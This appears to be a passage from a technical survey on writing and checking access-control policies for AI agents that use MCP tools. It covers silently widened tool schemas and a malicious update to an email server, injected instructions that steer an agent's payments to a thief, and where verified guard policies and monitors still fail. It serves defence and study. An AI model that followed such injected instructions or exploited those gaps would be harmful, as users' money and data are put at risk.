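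### Compatible updates that widen a tool

Developers usually consider an update safe if every old call still works. If V(S) is the set of calls that a schema S accepts, an update from S to S′ is compatible when V(S) ⊆ V(S′). This test is useful for avoiding broken programs but inadequate for security, because it doesn't limit which new calls S′ can accept.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, propose testing the opposite direction for every argument that could matter:

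values possible under S′ ⊆ values possible under S

Before the update, `bcc` could only be "absent". Afterwards it can be any address, so the test fails and the client suspends the tool until the user approves it again. By default, the test treats every argument as potentially relevant, so a provider can't evade it by giving an argument a harmless-looking name. It also accounts for declared defaults. The test is much like the check Progent makes when a policy changes, but it applies to changes in the tool.

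This works only if the old schema is closed, meaning that it rejects undeclared fields. With an open schema, a server could already have accepted `bcc` without declaring it. Ameur and colleagues therefore also treat opening a closed schema as a widening.

To find out whether real updates do this, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages from January 2025 to September 2026 and requested each release's list of tools. Tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times between successive releases. Of these changes, 580 were compatible, of which 412 (71%) widened the schema in some way. Most of the 412 were probably harmless, such as a new argument that limits the number of results. But the researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs.

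One of the 76 was in Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Its `execute_command` tool originally took a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. The next release added `shell`, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. A rule based on a command's text may no longer restrict what runs, because the same text can mean different things in different shells.

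These figures show that ordinary developers make risky changes without intending an attack. They don't show how common such changes are among MCP servers in general, because the sample isn't random and two packages account for most of the risky changes.

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight clients and related tools, and could determine how six of them behave when an approved tool's schema widens. None of the six asks for approval again. VS Code, for example, ties approvals to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so an approval still applies after the schema changes.

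### How often do tools change?

The largest study is Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the public MCP registry in August 2026. It covers 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900:

- 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses between versions.
- 40.6% had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, because the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.
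- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had moved a network address to a different host under the same registry name.

Most of these servers had edited descriptions, and an edit might only fix a typo, so "silent" sounds more alarming than it is. The 370 moves matter more. Kraishan expects most were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

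None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, so the census couldn't detect a renamed argument, a new argument such as `bcc` or a new tool, let alone a change in a tool's behaviour. It may have missed many changes that affect policies and counted many that don't.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days. Of the servers observed for long enough, 75.2% had entries that never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, but the description changed in only 3.3%. These figures are lower than the census's because they include servers with a single version and cover a shorter period.

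New servers changed most often. In a group that Bharti could follow from the start, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. An owner can't keep up by rechecking only the servers that changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new arrivals. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its text changes and the whole registry periodically. Bharti didn't observe tool definitions either.

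Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, did observe behaviour, though on a small scale. They sent the same requests to 59 read-only tools on 16 servers repeatedly over 77 days, with every server's version number fixed. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their usual variation:

- Three weather tools returned new weather data.
- A tool that recommends AWS documentation drifted until its answers no longer resembled the originals, while two other tools on the same server didn't change.
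- Three tools worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, because the server's version number didn't fix the version of a library it used.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice, and none of the seven changes seems likely to affect a policy. A weather tool, for example, is supposed to return updated weather. But the reinstalled tools show that code can change while its version number stays the same, and the documentation tool shows that a remote service can change without any update to the server.

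### Six years of Android's SELinux policy

Agent policies are too new to have a long history, but Android's SELinux policy has one. In *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution*, Im, Chen and Wallach (2018) analysed 16,100 revisions of it from January 2012 to August 2018. They counted both rules and "boxes", which are single combinations of a domain, a type, an object class and a permission. The number of boxes is therefore the size of the permit set.

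The two counts can move in opposite directions. In one revision between mid-2013 and mid-2015, Google cut the rules from about 1,000 to 200, while the boxes rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000. The revision put every program into a domain that could do almost anything. An administrator who measured the policy by its length would have missed that it now allowed nearly eleven times as much. In the revision's message, which began "Make all domains unconfined", Google promised to tighten the rules over time, and it did so over about a year and a half.

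Apart from that period, rules and boxes both grew roughly exponentially as Android gained services and supported more hardware. Small edits could add many boxes. When Google added a type for hardware makers' files and gave nearly all programs access to it, each new rule added more than 35,000 boxes on average. Another revision added the permission `map` to existing rules, which greatly increased the number of boxes but hardly changed the number of rules.

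Rules also came to overlap. By the end, 23 rules gave the main system process permission to search system directories. An engineer removing this permission would have to change all 23, and many of them don't mention that process by name. Im and colleagues attribute this to overlapping macros, which are abbreviations that expand into many rules. They add that the common use of `audit2allow` also makes policies messy.

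A permit set can grow without getting worse. After the discovery of Stagefright, a serious flaw in Android's media software, Google split the media service into several smaller services with fewer permissions each. The number of media-related rules and the number of boxes both rose sharply, but an attacker who took over one of the new services could do less than before. The count of boxes shows that the permit set changed, but someone still has to check whether the change was an improvement.

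### Hashes and signatures

The simplest remedy is to save a hash of each tool's definition, a short code that changes if any character in the definition does, and ask the owner for approval again when the hash changes. MCP doesn't require this. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes that MCP has no mandatory check on a server's identity or the integrity of its content.

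*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that adds both. The provider signs each definition, including its version number and the permissions it needs. The client verifies the signature, compares the definition's hash with the one the user approved, and asks for approval again if the content or version is new. If a tool offers an older version, as in the GitHub rollback, ETDI logs a warning and leaves the decision to the client. Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype but report no test results.

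A signature proves who wrote a tool's definition, but not that the tool follows it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server's code to upload financial documents but keeps the old version number. They suggest adding a hash of the interface behind the tool, but a tool can start secretly copying files or emails without changing that interface. A dishonest provider can also sign the old definition again.

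For a server that runs on the user's own machine, hashing the installed code and all its libraries is stronger. Someone who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line. But pinning a version also keeps out later security fixes. In Kim and Kang's tests, an old release of DBHub, a database server, let a call change data in read-only mode. A newer release with the same definition blocked the call.

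Asking again also takes up the owner's time. For the changes to existing tools that Ameur and colleagues collected over 21 months, different rules would have led to this many requests for approval:

| When the client asks again | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| Only changes that break old calls | 617 |
| Only changes that might widen the tool (SchemaCaps) | 645 |

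Of the 2,004 requests, 807 were only about titles or descriptions. Asking only when old calls break produces few requests but misses all 412 compatible widenings. SchemaCaps catches those with 28 more requests, which makes it the best of the four if the provider is honest. A dishonest provider could combine a change in behaviour with a narrower schema, and SchemaCaps would accept the update without a request.

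### Testing what a tool does

ProbeID is a way to detect changes in a tool's behaviour. When the owner first accepts a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 valid requests and saves the responses. Later, it repeats some or all of the requests and rejects the tool if the new responses differ too much from the saved ones.

Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing the agent's servers with altered copies that had the same definitions. The agent received wrong results from the altered servers in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both cases, so task completion alone wouldn't have revealed the wrong results. ProbeID didn't reject any of the genuine tools.

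Two altered tools accounted for all the remaining wrong results. One answers queries about stored mathematical objects. ProbeID's requests named objects that didn't exist, and both the original and the altered tool correctly reported them as not found.

This method is least useful for the tools that most need it. Repeatedly testing `send_email` means sending hundreds of emails, unless the owner has a test copy of the whole service. `postmark-mcp` could also return the same confirmation whether or not it had sent a blind copy. Blocking the server's access to unknown hosts, or checking the messages it sends, would be a better defence, though both require control over the machine that runs the server.

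### Why regenerating a policy changes other rules

If a generator wrote the policy, the obvious response to a changed tool is to run the generator again. This deals with a renamed argument easily, but it can also change rules that have nothing to do with the update. Suppose the email tool's `recipient` becomes `to`, and a language model translates the owner's written rules again:

| Written rule | Old condition | Regenerated condition |
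| --- | --- | --- |
| Email colleagues only | `recipient` ends with `@firm.com` | `to` ends with `@firm.com` |
| Pay suppliers up to $1,000 | `amount <= 1000` | `amount < 1000` |
| Correct suppliers' contact details | `field` is `phone` | `field` is `phone` or `email` |

Only the email rule needed to change. The new payment rule is a mistake. The old and new rules on contact details are both reasonable readings of the English, but under the new one an attacker can have a supplier's emails sent to a different address.

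Several things can cause such differences. A language model may give a different answer each time, and the provider may have replaced the model since the last run. The prompt usually contains every tool's definition, so editing one can affect how the model treats the others. If a validator rejects the first draft, the model may rewrite more than the faulty line.

Mining programs can do the same without any randomness. Under Xu and Stoller's formula, for example, hiring people in other departments was enough to broaden the rule for approving payments in accounts. Any mining program that scores the policy as a whole can alter a rule when something changes elsewhere.

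Regenerating only the rules that concern the changed tool is safer than regenerating the whole policy. This requires a record of which sentence each rule came from. AutoCedar, a system that produces Cedar policies from written rules, keeps such a record. This approach also misses rules that should change because of an update to another tool. A ban on sending files outside the company has to cover `send_email` as soon as that tool accepts attachments, even if the ban didn't mention email before.

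### Listing the decisions that changed

Change-impact analysis compares two policies by their decisions instead of their text. For an old policy P and a new policy P′, it finds two sets:

- newly allowed: A(P′) − A(P)
- newly blocked: A(P) − A(P′)

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that does this for policies in XACML, an older access-control language. Margrave represents each policy as a decision diagram, much as FIREMAN does for firewalls, and combines the two diagrams to find where the decisions differ.

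In one example, a university lets faculty assign grades and students receive them. An administrator adds teaching assistants, who should be able to assign internal grades but not the external grades that count officially. The administrator carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly allowed kinds of access, four of which involve external grades. The administrator can see the mistake without a formal specification, because adding assistants shouldn't have affected external grades. After the correction, the list contains only assistants and internal grades. The analysis took a negligible amount of time.

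For the regenerated office policy, the newly blocked calls would be payments of exactly $1,000, and the newly allowed ones would be changes to suppliers' email addresses. These differences are much easier to judge than two long policies side by side. Because the argument `recipient` was renamed `to`, the program will report every email as a change unless someone specifies that the two names refer to the same argument. A wrong match could hide a real difference.

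When the tool changes and the policy doesn't, comparing P with itself finds nothing. The comparison then has to include the schemas, because the calls that can go through are those that the policy allows and the tool accepts:

newly possible: (A(P) ∩ V(S′)) − (A(P) ∩ V(S))

For the `bcc` update, this is the set of emails to colleagues that are also blind-copied to someone. If only the server's behaviour changes, S′ equals S and the set is empty.

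Like Progent's check, the analysis takes the old policy as its standard, so it doesn't report errors that both versions share.

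## How can a policy be checked against what its owner meant?

A program can't compare a policy with its owner's intentions, because nobody has written down the intended set I. It can compare the policy with statements that the owner has made or approved, and for languages like Cedar this comparison is exact. But a policy that matches the statements can still be wrong if the statements are wrong or incomplete. In the main test of AutoCedar, the most thorough of the systems below, every finished policy that turned out to be wrong had passed all its checks.

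### Five checks, each stricter than the last

Suppose the owner of the accounts assistant wants it to pay suppliers up to $1,000, and only into the account on record. A program can check five things about a generated payment rule:

1. The rule parses and fits the schema.
2. It allows at least one payment but not every payment.
3. It keeps a stated invariant: no money goes to an account that isn't on record.
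4. It lies between stated limits. It must allow payments of up to $500 to the account on record, and it must not allow payments above $1,000 or to any other account.
5. It allows exactly the same payments as a reference policy, `amount <= 1000 && on_record`.

Each condition in this table belongs to a single allow rule for `send_money`, and `on_record` is short for the comparison with the vendor records.

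| Condition | Passes | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `amount <= 1000 && vendor_verified` | None | Fails check 1: the schema has no `vendor_verified` |
| No condition | 1 | Fails check 2: allows every payment |
| `amount <= 1000` | 1–2 | Fails check 3: can pay a thief |
| `amount <= 100 && on_record` | 1–3 | Fails check 4: refuses Hartley's $480 |
| `amount < 1000 && on_record` | 1–4 | Fails check 5: refuses exactly $1,000 |
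| `amount <= 1000 && on_record` | 1–5 | Can pay the same invoice twice |

The last policy passes every check, but if the owner expected the assistant to pay each invoice only once, the policy and the reference are wrong in the same way.

The first two checks need only a schema, so AWS's policy generator and Mondl and colleagues' pipeline can run them on any policy. Each later check requires the owner to state more. Progent's narrowing check does half of the fourth, using the previous policy as the upper limit. The order of the checks assumes that the owner's statements agree with one another. If the reference policy allowed payments to strangers, a copy of it would pass check 5 but fail check 3.

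### How Zelkova compares cloud policies

AWS uses a tool called Zelkova to check its customers' cloud policies against invariants and limits. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes how it worked in 2018. Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula about who is asking, what they want to do, and to which resource. The formula is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

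In one example, a university course keeps its exam and the answers in a folder. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers:

```
X = (student AND exam) OR (assistant AND (exam OR answers))
Y = in_folder AND NOT (student AND answers)
```

A solver checks whether Y allows everything X does by searching for a request that X allows but Y denies. There is none, so Y passes if X is the lower limit. But Y also lets students read the class list and lets anyone outside the university read the answers. Only a check against an upper limit can detect these extra permissions.

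Zelkova's users write such limits as policies too. The university might want people to read files only from its own network. An administrator can express this as a policy with two statements:

1. Allow reading files if the request comes from the university's network.
2. Allow every other action.

The second statement is there so that only file reads can break the limit. Y breaks it because Y allows reads from anywhere.

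A solver also catches differences that are hard to see in the text. Backes and colleagues compare two policies that let anyone send messages to a queue if the message's source is `mytopic`. One puts `ForAllValues:` before the comparison, which makes the condition true when a request has no source. Under that policy alone, anyone can send messages by leaving out the source. A search for wildcards would treat the two policies alike.

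Comparing AWS policies is extremely hard for a computer in the worst case, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. AWS's services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. At that time, Zelkova didn't return an example request when a check failed, but Cedar's solver-based comparison now does.

### Counting the requests a policy allows

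Comparing two policies can show that one allows more than the other, but not how much more. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) measures the difference with a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a formula instead of finding one. The count requires a limit on the length of names, because otherwise there would be infinitely many names.

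The first example simplifies the policy behind a data breach at the bank Capital One. The policy allowed a server to read files in any storage bucket. If names are limited to 20 characters, this policy allows reading about 2.5 × 10³⁶ more resources than one restricted to a single bucket.

The second example is a policy for AWS's own support systems. In December 2021, AWS extended it and accidentally included `GetObject`, the permission to read customers' files. A bot published the change on GitHub, users there raised the alarm, and AWS removed the permission. For simplified versions of the policy, with names of up to 100 characters, the counts were:

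| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With `GetObject` | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Eiers and colleagues say `GetObject` increased the number of allowed requests by almost an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it added only about a quarter. The corrected policy still allows roughly 4 × 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original. Removing an action such as `DescribeJob` leaves the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵, so the count can distinguish it from `GetObject`. But the count measures how many names an action could apply to, not how much harm the action could do.

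Counting is more useful when the owner knows roughly what the number should be. One policy was supposed to admit a specific set of users, but the count was 84 billion possible user IDs. Removing one entry that ended in a wildcard reduced the count to two.

According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS's check for public access is based on the idea that a policy should refer to only a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users. Access beyond them counts as public. Internet addresses need separate treatment because one trusted office network can contain thousands of them.

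Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan also use counting to tighten policies automatically, in *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (2023). The owner supplies a maximum count and a list of requests that must stay allowed, and the program repeatedly reduces the policy to meet both. The list matters because a maximum count doesn't determine which requests to remove. For example, in the accounts assistant's first policy, A(P) and I each had five members but differed on four calls.

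### ActGov: searching for a record that breaks an invariant

An invariant for an agent may depend on more than a call's arguments. "Never pay an account that a planted instruction supplied" depends on where the account number came from. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, deal with this by describing each call with a fixed set of facts, which together form a record. Each fact has only a few possible values:

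- Ordinary code fills in facts such as whether the tool sends anything out and whether the user's task permits that.
- A language model fills in most of the facts that depend on meaning. For each argument, it chooses a source, such as "explicit user target" or "untrusted injected content", and a role, such as "payment payee".
- Other facts combine these, for example whether a download link belongs to the website the agent was using for the task.

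Because the set of possible records is finite, a solver can search all of it before anyone deploys the policy. For each invariant, it looks for a record r and a decision v such that:

r is possible AND the policy gives decision v for r AND v breaks the invariant for r

Suppose the accounts assistant's policy allows any payment when the task involves paying someone. The solver would find a record with an outgoing payment, a task that permits payments, a payee taken from injected content, and the decision "allow". ActGov would send this counterexample back for another round of changes. Once a new rule forbids payments to payees taken from injected content, the search finds no counterexample, which proves that the policy satisfies this invariant for every possible record.

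The proof doesn't cover how the record gets its values. If the model wrongly concludes from an email that the user supplied the thief's account number, the record will contain "explicit user target", and the policy will allow the payment, which is the correct decision for that record. Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by asking the model a narrow question with a fixed list of answers, but the model still has to read text that an attacker may have written.

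GPT-5.5 proposed the policies' rules over ten rounds, using half of the benchmarks' attack cases, and people reviewed the result. The policies were then tested on the other half with four models. The last two rows of this table show the results when a policy built for one benchmark was used on the other, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Test | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | With ActGov | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With ActGov |
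| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDyn | 46.7–76.7% | 43.3–66.7% | 3.6–11.1% | 0.4–0.7% |
| AgentDojo | 65.3–87.8% | 61.2–75.5% | 3.1–6.9% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, policy from AgentDojo | 76.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, policy from AgentDyn | 87.8% | 22.4% | 6.1% | 0% |

With ActGov, at most two of the 280 attacks in AgentDyn succeeded against any model, but few had succeeded without a defence. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ActGov cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 8.6% to 0.7%, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 76.7% to 60.0%. Whether the added security is worth the lost tasks depends on how bad a successful attack would be.

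The collapse on unfamiliar tasks is probably related to how specific the rules are. One rule forbids checking a bank balance after a payment unless the task calls for it, and another covers overwriting files on GitHub. The proofs hold on both benchmarks because they concern only what the policy must forbid, and no check required the policy to allow any particular task.

The same weakness appeared when Zhang and colleagues removed human review and used half the training data for five rounds of refinement. Policies from three different models let through at most 0.7% of attacks, but the agent completed between 28.3% and 53.3% of ordinary tasks, and the less successful models wrote stricter policies.

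### Proofs about a specification that a model wrote

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go from an English security request to a policy written as a Python function. One prompt has a model write the function, and another has it write the constraints that the function must satisfy. The system then refines both in three stages:

1. A model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
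2. A model writes tests for the function and corrects the code until it passes.
3. Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code, checks the function against the constraints.

The third stage proves a statement of the form {before} policy {after}, which means that if the first condition holds when the function starts, the second holds when it ends. For example, if the amount is above $1,000, the function returns "deny".

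The proof can't detect a mistake that the function and the constraints share. If both treat an amount in cents as dollars, for example, Nagini will confirm that they agree. Such shared mistakes are likely, because the model that revises the constraints receives the previous version of the function. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is sound only if the user checks that the constraints match the intention. At run time, VeriGuard has the same weak point as ActGov, because a model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's inputs and outputs.

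On the ASB benchmark, attacks on the four models tested succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average without a defence, and VeriGuard reduced this to 0% for all four. A simpler baseline, which asks a language model directly whether each action breaks the policy, also stopped every attack. But agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the baseline, for example 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

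Much of that advantage may come from how VeriGuard responds to violations. The agent completed 63.3% of tasks when VeriGuard blocked the offending tool call, told the agent which rule it broke and asked for a new plan, but only 44.6% when VeriGuard just blocked the call. The proofs can't explain the security result, because attack success reached 0% before Miculicich and colleagues added the proof stage. Proofs might still help against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

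In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) instead use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the monitor itself decides every call as the policy language defines. Their policies for three customer-service settings contain 45 rules, which they drafted with a model and corrected by hand. Agents without the monitor made at least 33 calls that these rules forbid, and agents with it made none.

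Sankar and colleagues point out that the proofs don't catch mistakes or omissions in the drafting. A language model judged that 6.5% of runs with the monitor and feedback still broke the original English rules, even though the formal policy allowed every call in them. An audit of 88 such runs found that the judge was wrong about some of them and that the formal policy was missing some requirements.

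### AutoCedar: limits built from approved statements

AutoCedar has a reviewer approve the specification in small pieces, and calculates the limits from those pieces before a model writes the policy. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe these steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the written rules into sentences and labels each one.
2. A model proposes a Cedar schema, one declaration at a time, unless the application already has one.
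3. The model draws up an "intent map", which records the actions that each sentence concerns. It also records whether the sentence gives people a way to get permission or restricts everyone.
4. For each requirement, the model writes one small Cedar condition.
5. Code calculates floors and ceilings from the approved conditions.
6. The model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against the floors and ceilings.

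The reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, approves or rejects the results of steps 2, 3 and 4. Before the reviewer sees a condition, automatic checks reject it only if it can't be right, meaning that it doesn't fit the schema, can never be true or is always true.

As in RAISE's checks, a floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow and a ceiling limits what it may allow, but AutoCedar derives both from the owner's text. It applies them separately to each combination of user type, action and resource type. For one such combination q, the policy P must satisfy:

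L(q) ⊆ A(P) ∩ q ⊆ U(q)

L(q) contains every request that at least one floor includes, and U(q) contains every request in q that all the ceilings allow.

If the written rules list every way to get permission for q, AutoCedar makes the ceiling equal to the floors combined, so the policy must match them exactly. If the list may be incomplete, only the restrictions become ceilings, and the policy may allow or refuse anything between the floors and those ceilings. When the text doesn't make clear whether the list is complete, AutoCedar leaves the decision to the reviewer.

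### The music album

In Vatsa and colleagues' example, a musician shares a new album through a web app. The first of the six sentences is an introduction with no requirement. The others are:

| Sentence | Condition | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2. Requests not described here are denied | | Makes the lists complete |
| 3. Band members may download any track | `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)` | One way to download |
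| 4. The producer may also download any track | `principal.isProducer` | Another way to download |
| 5. No one may download a track that is under embargo | `!resource.underEmbargo` | Restricts all downloads |
| 6. Fans may stream a track once it is released | `principal.isFan && resource.isReleased` | The only way to stream |

The intent map settles an ambiguity in the fourth sentence. "The producer may also download" could mean that producers need not be in the band, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The model chose the first reading. The restriction in sentence 5 applies to both ways of downloading, so the limits are:

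```
Floor 1 (download):   in the album's band AND not under embargo
Floor 2 (download):   a producer AND not under embargo
Floor 3 (stream):     a fan AND the track is released
Ceiling (download):   floor 1 OR floor 2
Ceiling (stream):     floor 3
```

The first policy passed all seven checks with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the model and a language model as the reviewer. The checks were three floors, two ceilings, and one runtime-error check for each of the two actions. The policy has three permit rules and one rule that forbids downloading tracks under embargo.

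The limits force a decision on every download and stream, including some that the musician may not have thought about:

| Request | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| A band member downloads a track that isn't under embargo | Allow |
| The producer downloads a track under embargo | Refuse |
| A fan who isn't in the band or a producer downloads a released track | Refuse |
| A fan streams a released track | Allow |
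| A band member who isn't marked as a fan streams a released track | Refuse |
| The producer of a different album downloads a track that isn't under embargo | Allow |

The last two decisions are probably wrong. The first follows the written rules, which leave out streaming by the band, but perhaps not the musician's wishes. The second comes from the condition `isProducer`, which is true of anyone marked as a producer, whatever they have produced. Vatsa and colleagues use this case to show how a correction works. If the reviewer decides that sentence 4 means only this album's producer, AutoCedar adds a producer to the schema's description of an album and rewrites that one condition, leaving the other approvals in place.

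The schema could have caused a similar problem with the band. If it had given each user a role such as "band member", the policy would have admitted the members of every band in the app. The later checks could not have caught this, because they all use the same schema.

### Counterexamples and repair

To show what happens when a policy fails, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand. The solver returned a request that the policy allows but the ceiling doesn't, in which a producer who isn't in the band downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar put this request into a repair message with the ceiling, the relevant rules and an instruction to tighten the policy.

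The model is told to tighten the policy if a ceiling fails and to loosen it if a floor fails. Suppose the embargo rule had forbidden streaming as well as downloading. The solver would find that the policy blocks a fan from streaming a released track that is still under embargo. Floor 3 would fail, and the model would have to loosen the policy. The ceilings and floors stay fixed during repairs, so the model can't pass by weakening them. It gets 20 attempts by default.

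To measure how much the messages help, Vatsa and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 100 tasks that came with a schema and a set of limits:

| What the model received | Tasks passed | Average violations left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schema and written rules, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Schema and limits, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated attempts with the verifier's own messages | 94 | 0.10 |
| Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's messages | 100 | 0 |

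The model didn't pass more often when it was shown the limits, but its failed policies came much closer to passing. Repeated attempts with feedback fixed most of those failures, and AutoCedar's clearer messages fixed the last six. GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both eventually passed all 221 tasks in the full set.

A model can meet limits that someone else has set, as these results show, but getting the limits right is harder. Meeting the limits that AutoCedar calculates itself is easier than it looks, because the floors joined together already form a policy that passes. The model's version may be easier to read, since it can state the embargo once instead of repeating it in every rule.

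### All the wrong policies passed their own checks

Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar with direct prompting on 200 cases with known answers. They started from structured specifications, compiled each into a reference policy, and had a language model rewrite it as a requirement in ordinary language. Both methods used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, and received the same requirement and schema. A solver then checked whether each generated policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference.

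| | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to the reference | 178 (89%) | 132 (66%) |
| Different from the reference | 19 | 68 |
| Not completed | 3 | 0 |

This is a large improvement, though AutoCedar makes many more model calls. All 197 policies it completed satisfied their limits, but about one in ten of them was still wrong.

In all 19 wrong cases, the limits themselves ruled out the reference policy. The floor alone was wrong in 16 cases, the ceiling alone in two, and both in one. A wrong floor contains requests that the reference denies, so at least 17 of the 19 policies allowed too much. People are less likely to notice this kind of error in use.

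In these cases, the solver enforced the mistake. A correct policy would have refused a request in the floor, and AutoCedar would have prompted the model to loosen it. Eiers and colleagues warn in their work on counting that when a policy and a stated property disagree, the error may be in the property. AutoCedar can send a faulty condition back for review, but when a policy fails a check, it has the model revise the policy.

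In a second test, Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 requests with known answers from real requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Directly generated schemas could express 253, and their policies decided 109 correctly. About four-fifths of the difference in correct decisions came from the medical records, where the directly generated schema's categories were too broad to capture distinctions the rules depended on.

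Accuracy on ordinary documents may be lower than 89%, because the 200 requirements came from precise specifications and are clearer than most written rules. A language model did the reviewing in these tests. Vatsa and colleagues showed finished policies to human readers but haven't yet tested AutoCedar with people approving the conditions.

AutoCedar also calculates limits only for actions that the text allows or restricts, so it doesn't check actions that the text never mentions. If the album app's schema had a `deleteTrack` action and the model added a rule letting anyone use it, the policy would still pass, even though sentence 2 denies everything not described. When the text includes a sentence like that, a ceiling that denies every unmentioned action would catch this rule.

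### Can text and policy agree on every decision?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets a stricter standard, which it calls mutual entailment. The written text and the formal policy must agree on whether to allow an action in every state that the system can reach. The position paper argues that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous and any automatic judgement about its meaning may be wrong. It identifies three open problems:

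- Grounding: somebody has to define terms that the text uses but doesn't explain, such as which data is sensitive or which websites are trusted.
- Checkability: restricting the form of the text or the policy might make judgements of agreement reliable enough to use.
- Synthesis: a translator should come with a limit on how far its policy can differ from the text, and should be able to update the policy as the text changes.

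AutoCedar makes some progress on the first two problems. Its reviewer approves the vocabulary and then judges one sentence at a time, which is easier than judging a whole policy. It doesn't provide the limit needed for the third problem, because the 19 errors in 197 policies are an average over test cases and don't bound the error in any particular policy.

The standard is also incomplete when the text is. Agreement on every decision requires the text to contain every decision, and most texts contain only some. If the text allows some requests, forbids others and doesn't address the rest, the most that a check can require is:

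requests the text allows ⊆ A(P) ⊆ all requests except those the text forbids

This again sets a floor and a ceiling, and many policies can lie between them. Suppose the musician leaves out the sentence that denies everything else, and the reviewer treats the list of people who may stream as incomplete. A policy that lets only fans stream would pass, but so would one that lets anyone stream every unreleased track, because the text doesn't restrict streaming.

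Default deny would choose the first policy, which is usually safer. But default deny is a convention for handling missing permissions. It doesn't show what the musician wanted, and it would keep the band from streaming its own songs. Asking whether the list is complete doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people can easily answer yes when they have forgotten a case.

Owners may find it easier to judge a policy's consequences than to specify everything in advance. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how AWS's IAM Access Analyzer takes this approach to cloud permissions. It shows customers properties of their existing policies and lets them decide which ones are intended, so they don't have to write security properties themselves. For the album, the equivalent would be to tell the musician that any producer in the app can download the tracks and that the band can't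 stream them.

A solver could find such cases by searching for requests that two plausible readings of a sentence would decide differently. A model counter could estimate how many requests remain undecided between the floor and the ceiling, though, as with `GetObject`, even a few could include the ones that matter most. The schema must also be able to express the owner's answers. If it records only whether someone is a producer, the musician can object to admitting all producers, but no rule can single out this album's producer until somebody adds to the schema who produces which album.

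## Do people catch the errors when they review a policy?

People often miss the errors, especially when they have to read the rules themselves or approve a long series of requests. They do much better when a program works out what a policy allows and shows them the result. There is little direct evidence about policies that a language model wrote for an agent. Most of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as fixing file permissions, confining programs and approving a coding agent's commands.

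### Administrators who fix a refusal

When a policy blocks legitimate work, somebody has to loosen it. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined 486 such problems posted on forums and mailing lists. Administrators resolved 38.1% of the problems with changes that granted too much access. Many of them had changed settings by trial and error until access was allowed. According to the study, this is partly because software often denies access without explaining why. People who ask for help online may have harder problems or less experience than other administrators, so the share could be lower elsewhere.

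The owner of the accounts assistant could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant can't email Priya, the owner can allow email to Priya, to the whole company or to anyone. All three changes let the assistant email Priya, and its later behaviour doesn't show that the third was too broad.

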